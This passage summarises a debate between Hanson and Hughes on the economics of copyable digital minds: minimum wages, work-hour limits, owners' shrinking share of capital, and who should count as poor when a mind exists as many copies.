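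Hughes would rather regulate work. He proposes laws like those that protect human employees, including a 50-hour limit on the work week and a rule that digital minds get at least 30% of their computing time for themselves. Hanson answers that any law that greatly raised wages would prevent most copies from existing, and Hughes agrees that it would reduce the incentive to make them. In the example, a minimum wage of $10,000 would limit the number of workers to 25 million instead of 2.5 billion. A high minimum wage is therefore another way of limiting reproduction, and it needs similar enforcement. Hanson guesses that regulation could raise wages to at most about ten times their unregulated level, because beyond that evading it would become too profitable.

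Lasting ownership would protect the owners, though it would not stop wages from falling. The notes in *Superintelligence 18* describe mass human poverty as fairly unlikely if humans keep some of their investments, avoid losing too much to theft or clever dealing, and don't multiply too fast. Hanson thinks the best protection against theft is to let digital minds live, lend and trade alongside humans under the same laws. He expects a group to be more likely to rebel if it is segregated or treated as property.

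Owners who spend part of their income would still see their share of the world's capital shrink. Suppose the world's capital grows by 45% a year, while a family that lives off its investments grows its own by 35%. After ten years the family is 20 times richer, but its share of the world's capital has halved. If land prices rose as fast as total capital, the family could buy only half as much land as before. Hanson tells people who don't want to be copied to expect rich but marginal descendants. Those descendants would be comfortable only if the things humans need did not become too expensive.

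### A minimum above subsistence

Accepting subsistence also means giving up any guarantee of a higher income. In the example, 2.5 billion workers earn $1,000 each. Raising their incomes to $2,000 would cost $2.5 trillion a year, which is all the income of the owners of land and factories. The raise would also make further copies profitable, so the cost would keep rising.

At a population of 2.5 billion, a guarantee of exactly $1,000 would pay workers nothing extra, because they all already earn that much. But it would remove the reason to stop copying at that point. If the number of workers rose to 10 billion, the wage would fall to $500, and topping it up to $1,000 would cost $5 trillion, again the owners' entire income. The population stays at 2.5 billion only if minds that can't earn their running costs, and have no other money, shut down.

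Taxing the owners could still help some of the poor, but Hanson asks Hughes which poor he means. A copy earning $1,000 a year has less money than a human with $5,000, but the copy can live on its income, while the human can't if he needs $10,000. And if the copy belongs to a family of a million copies, the family earns $1 billion a year. Hughes answers that money should go from rich to poor whatever kind of being they are, though he admits he doesn't know whether a family of copies should count as one rich individual or a million poor ones.
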